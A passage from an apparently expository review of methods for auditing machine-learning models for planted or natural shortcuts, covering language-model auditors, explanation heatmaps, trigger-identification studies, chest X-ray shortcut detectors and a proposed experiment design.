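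False alarms were far more common. In 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, or 88%, the language model reported at least one problem. Some of these reports were correct, because two of the four kinds of model make predictions that move in steps by design, and many of the reported problems were small but real steps. A stricter count includes only the first problem on each list. Liu and Yang could not find that problem in the model in 11 of the 24 clean runs, or 46%, and it passed their check in six.

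The same difficulty would arise with images. A network trained without the planted shortcut may still have learned a natural one, such as a curb, and an auditor who reports the curb is right. Experimenters can check every report separately or count false alarms only for the planted shortcut.

### Whether a more accurate surrogate finds more flaws

Each audit also had to produce a *surrogate*, a readable formula that imitates the audited model. The language model's surrogates differed from the audited models' log odds by 0.126 on average, and a human analyst's differed by 0.186. The analyst fitted surrogates but did not search for flaws, so the results cannot show which of the two was the better auditor.

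Liu and Yang didn't test whether surrogate accuracy predicted detection, but their results can be broken down by type of model.

| Audited model | Mean difference, language model | Mean difference, analyst | Flaws found by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.077 | 5 of 6 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.085 | 0.155 | 6 of 6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.141 | 0.209 | 6 of 6 |
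| Neural network | 0.269 | 0.302 | 6 of 6 |

The only missed flaw was in the type of model with the most accurate surrogates. One miss is too little to establish a pattern, but a surrogate's accuracy is probably only weakly related to whether it reveals a flaw, because a flaw that affects few cases barely changes the average difference between the surrogate and the model. One planted reversal changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, by an average of 3.85. A surrogate that was perfect except for missing this reversal would have a mean difference of about 0.04. Similarly, a BagNet could agree with a black box on nearly all street photographs and still lack the shortcut behind a rare error.

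The language model and the analyst also fitted their surrogates to the audited models' outputs, so these surrogates are more closely linked to the audited models than the BagNet is to its black box.

### Finding a shortcut without knowing what to look for

An auditor can test a shortcut only after someone suspects it. Adebayo and colleagues examined whether explanations of a network's decisions can raise that suspicion. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, then compared explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. The explanations were heatmaps of important pixels, scores for concepts chosen by the user, and rankings of influential training images.

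Heatmaps of the shortcut networks highlighted the tag when it was in the test image. On images without the tag, none of the methods reliably revealed that anything was wrong, and an auditor who doesn't know about the tag may well be looking at such images.

The heatmaps also highlighted the tag in clean networks that did not use it. The researchers measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, the four heatmap methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on shortcut networks and 0.73 to 0.81 on clean ones. The simplest method scored higher on clean networks (0.76) than on shortcut networks (0.71). Someone who relied on such a heatmap would wrongly flag almost any conspicuous object as a shortcut.

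In one study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who didn't know about the possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the networks that relied on them. Their median rating for these networks was 3 when they saw any of the explanations and 4 when they saw none. Among participants who did know, only those shown concept scores gave these networks a median rating below 3.

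In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that explanations can contain the necessary information even if people can't see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones, plus a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which group a network belonged to. On images of simple shapes with a small square as the signal, this classifier was right 80% of the time with heatmaps and 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

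This answers only part of the objection, because the classifier had learned from explanations of 70 other networks with the same planted square, whereas an auditor looking for a new shortcut has no such examples. The result still suggests that software could recognise a familiar type of shortcut in explanations that people find uninformative.

People also struggled in the benchmark with 12 implanted triggers. Casper and colleagues showed participants images generated by nine tools, including their search for natural patches that mislead the network, and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people identify the triggers more than half of the time, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. The participants had an easier task than an auditor, who has no list of options. The quiz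 included no network without a trigger, so it measured misses but not false alarms.

Redundant shortcuts are especially easy to miss. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 image recognition models with planted dependencies. Each model lowers its score for an object when a chosen attribute is absent, for example when a bird is not on a beach. A language-model agent investigates the models by generating and editing images and recording the scores.

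The researchers built ten more models with two planted attributes each. The agent found both attributes in four of the five models that required them together, but in only one of the five where either was enough. Li and colleagues think it probably stopped searching after finding one. A removal test can also miss the attributes in an either-or model, because when one is removed the other is still enough, as with the marker and the bright border in the invented X-ray network. All these models contain a planted dependency, so this benchmark doesn't provide a false-alarm rate either.

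### Shortcut detectives for chest X-rays

Experimenters can also check a detection method on known cases before using it. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues did this with "shortcut detectives", networks that detect differences in image contrast or sharpness. Contrast and sharpness, like the laterality markers, vary between hospitals and can act as shortcuts.

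To train a detective, the researchers randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two groups and changed the contrast or sharpness of one group. The images showed no disease, so a network could separate the groups only by this change.

Each detective then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays. The first checked for false alarms on a dataset without the shortcut. The detective should not be able to separate positive from negative images there, so its area under the ROC curve should be close to 0.5. The second checked for misses on the same dataset with the shortcut added, where the area should be close to 1. The detectives scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on the first test and 1 on the second.

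The rule for using the detectives is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues say a dataset contains the shortcut if the area under the curve differs significantly from 0.5. Two of the sharpness detectives scored 0.56 on the clean dataset, with confidence intervals that excluded 0.5, so this rule would have produced false alarms in their own test. The rule should also require a minimum effect size.

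A detective tests a dataset and never queries the network trained on it. On COVIDx, a public collection of X-rays, the areas were 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, so both features predict the diagnosis there and a network trained on COVIDx could exploit them. The researchers trained such a network, and its area fell from 1.00 on COVIDx test images to between 0.57 and 0.61 on three other collections. The drop suggests that the network had learned some shortcut, but doesn't show whether it was sharpness, contrast or something else.

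### The missing experiment with patches

No published study appears to have measured how often tests using patches carried from a proxy to a separate image classifier miss real shortcuts or flag false ones. Rosenzweig and colleagues planted no shortcut, so their results provide neither rate. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) edited images to change one classifier's output, fed the altered images to other classifiers and detected spurious correlations that they had created themselves. But they generated whole images instead of pasting patches.

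The driving images would suit the missing experiment because their pixel labels identify features such as trash cans. An experimenter could select training images so that trash cans appear in 90% of the "car" images and 10% of the "no-car" images. In the clean training set, they would appear in half the images in each class, so that the clean networks also learn what trash cans look like. If too few images show trash cans, the experimenter could use a more common feature.

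Selecting photographs rather than editing them leaves no pasted edges in the training data. It also lets the experimenter use unedited test photographs to check whether each network learned the shortcut, with the clean networks used to correct for differences in difficulty. This check establishes the right answer without relying on the insertion test being evaluated.

The experimenter should train many black boxes and proxies on each dataset, with different random seeds, and pair them in all four ways.

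| Proxy's training data | Black box's training data | What the pair measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Shortcut | Misses when both networks could learn the shortcut |
| Shortcut | Clean | False alarms in the test on the black box |
| Clean | Shortcut | Misses when the proxy has no reason to suggest the shortcut |
| Clean | Clean | False alarms in the whole procedure |

Measuring the insertion test's false-alarm rate requires pairing a shortcut-trained proxy with a clean black box. A clean proxy would rarely suggest a trash can as a shortcut, so the auditor would rarely test one on the black box. The whole procedure could then have a low false-alarm rate even if the insertion test was poor.

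The proxy's misses also need to be counted separately from the test's. Suppose 20 black boxes have learned the shortcut, the proxies suggest a trash can for 16 of them, and the insertion test confirms it for 12. The overall miss rate is 8 ÷ 20 = 40%. The proxies caused four of these misses, which only a better proxy could prevent. The test caused the other four, so it missed 4 ÷ 16 = 25% of the candidates it received.

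The experimenter could directly compare the three views of confirmation by running insertion and removal tests on the same networks, both as simple flip counts and with comparison patches and a minimum effect. The experimenter should also weaken the correlation in some training sets, so that the networks rely only slightly on trash cans, and add a redundant second shortcut to others.

The precision of the error rates depends on the number of black boxes, not on the number of insertions or proxies. If a test raises no false alarms on 20 clean black boxes, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 clean black boxes with no false alarms.
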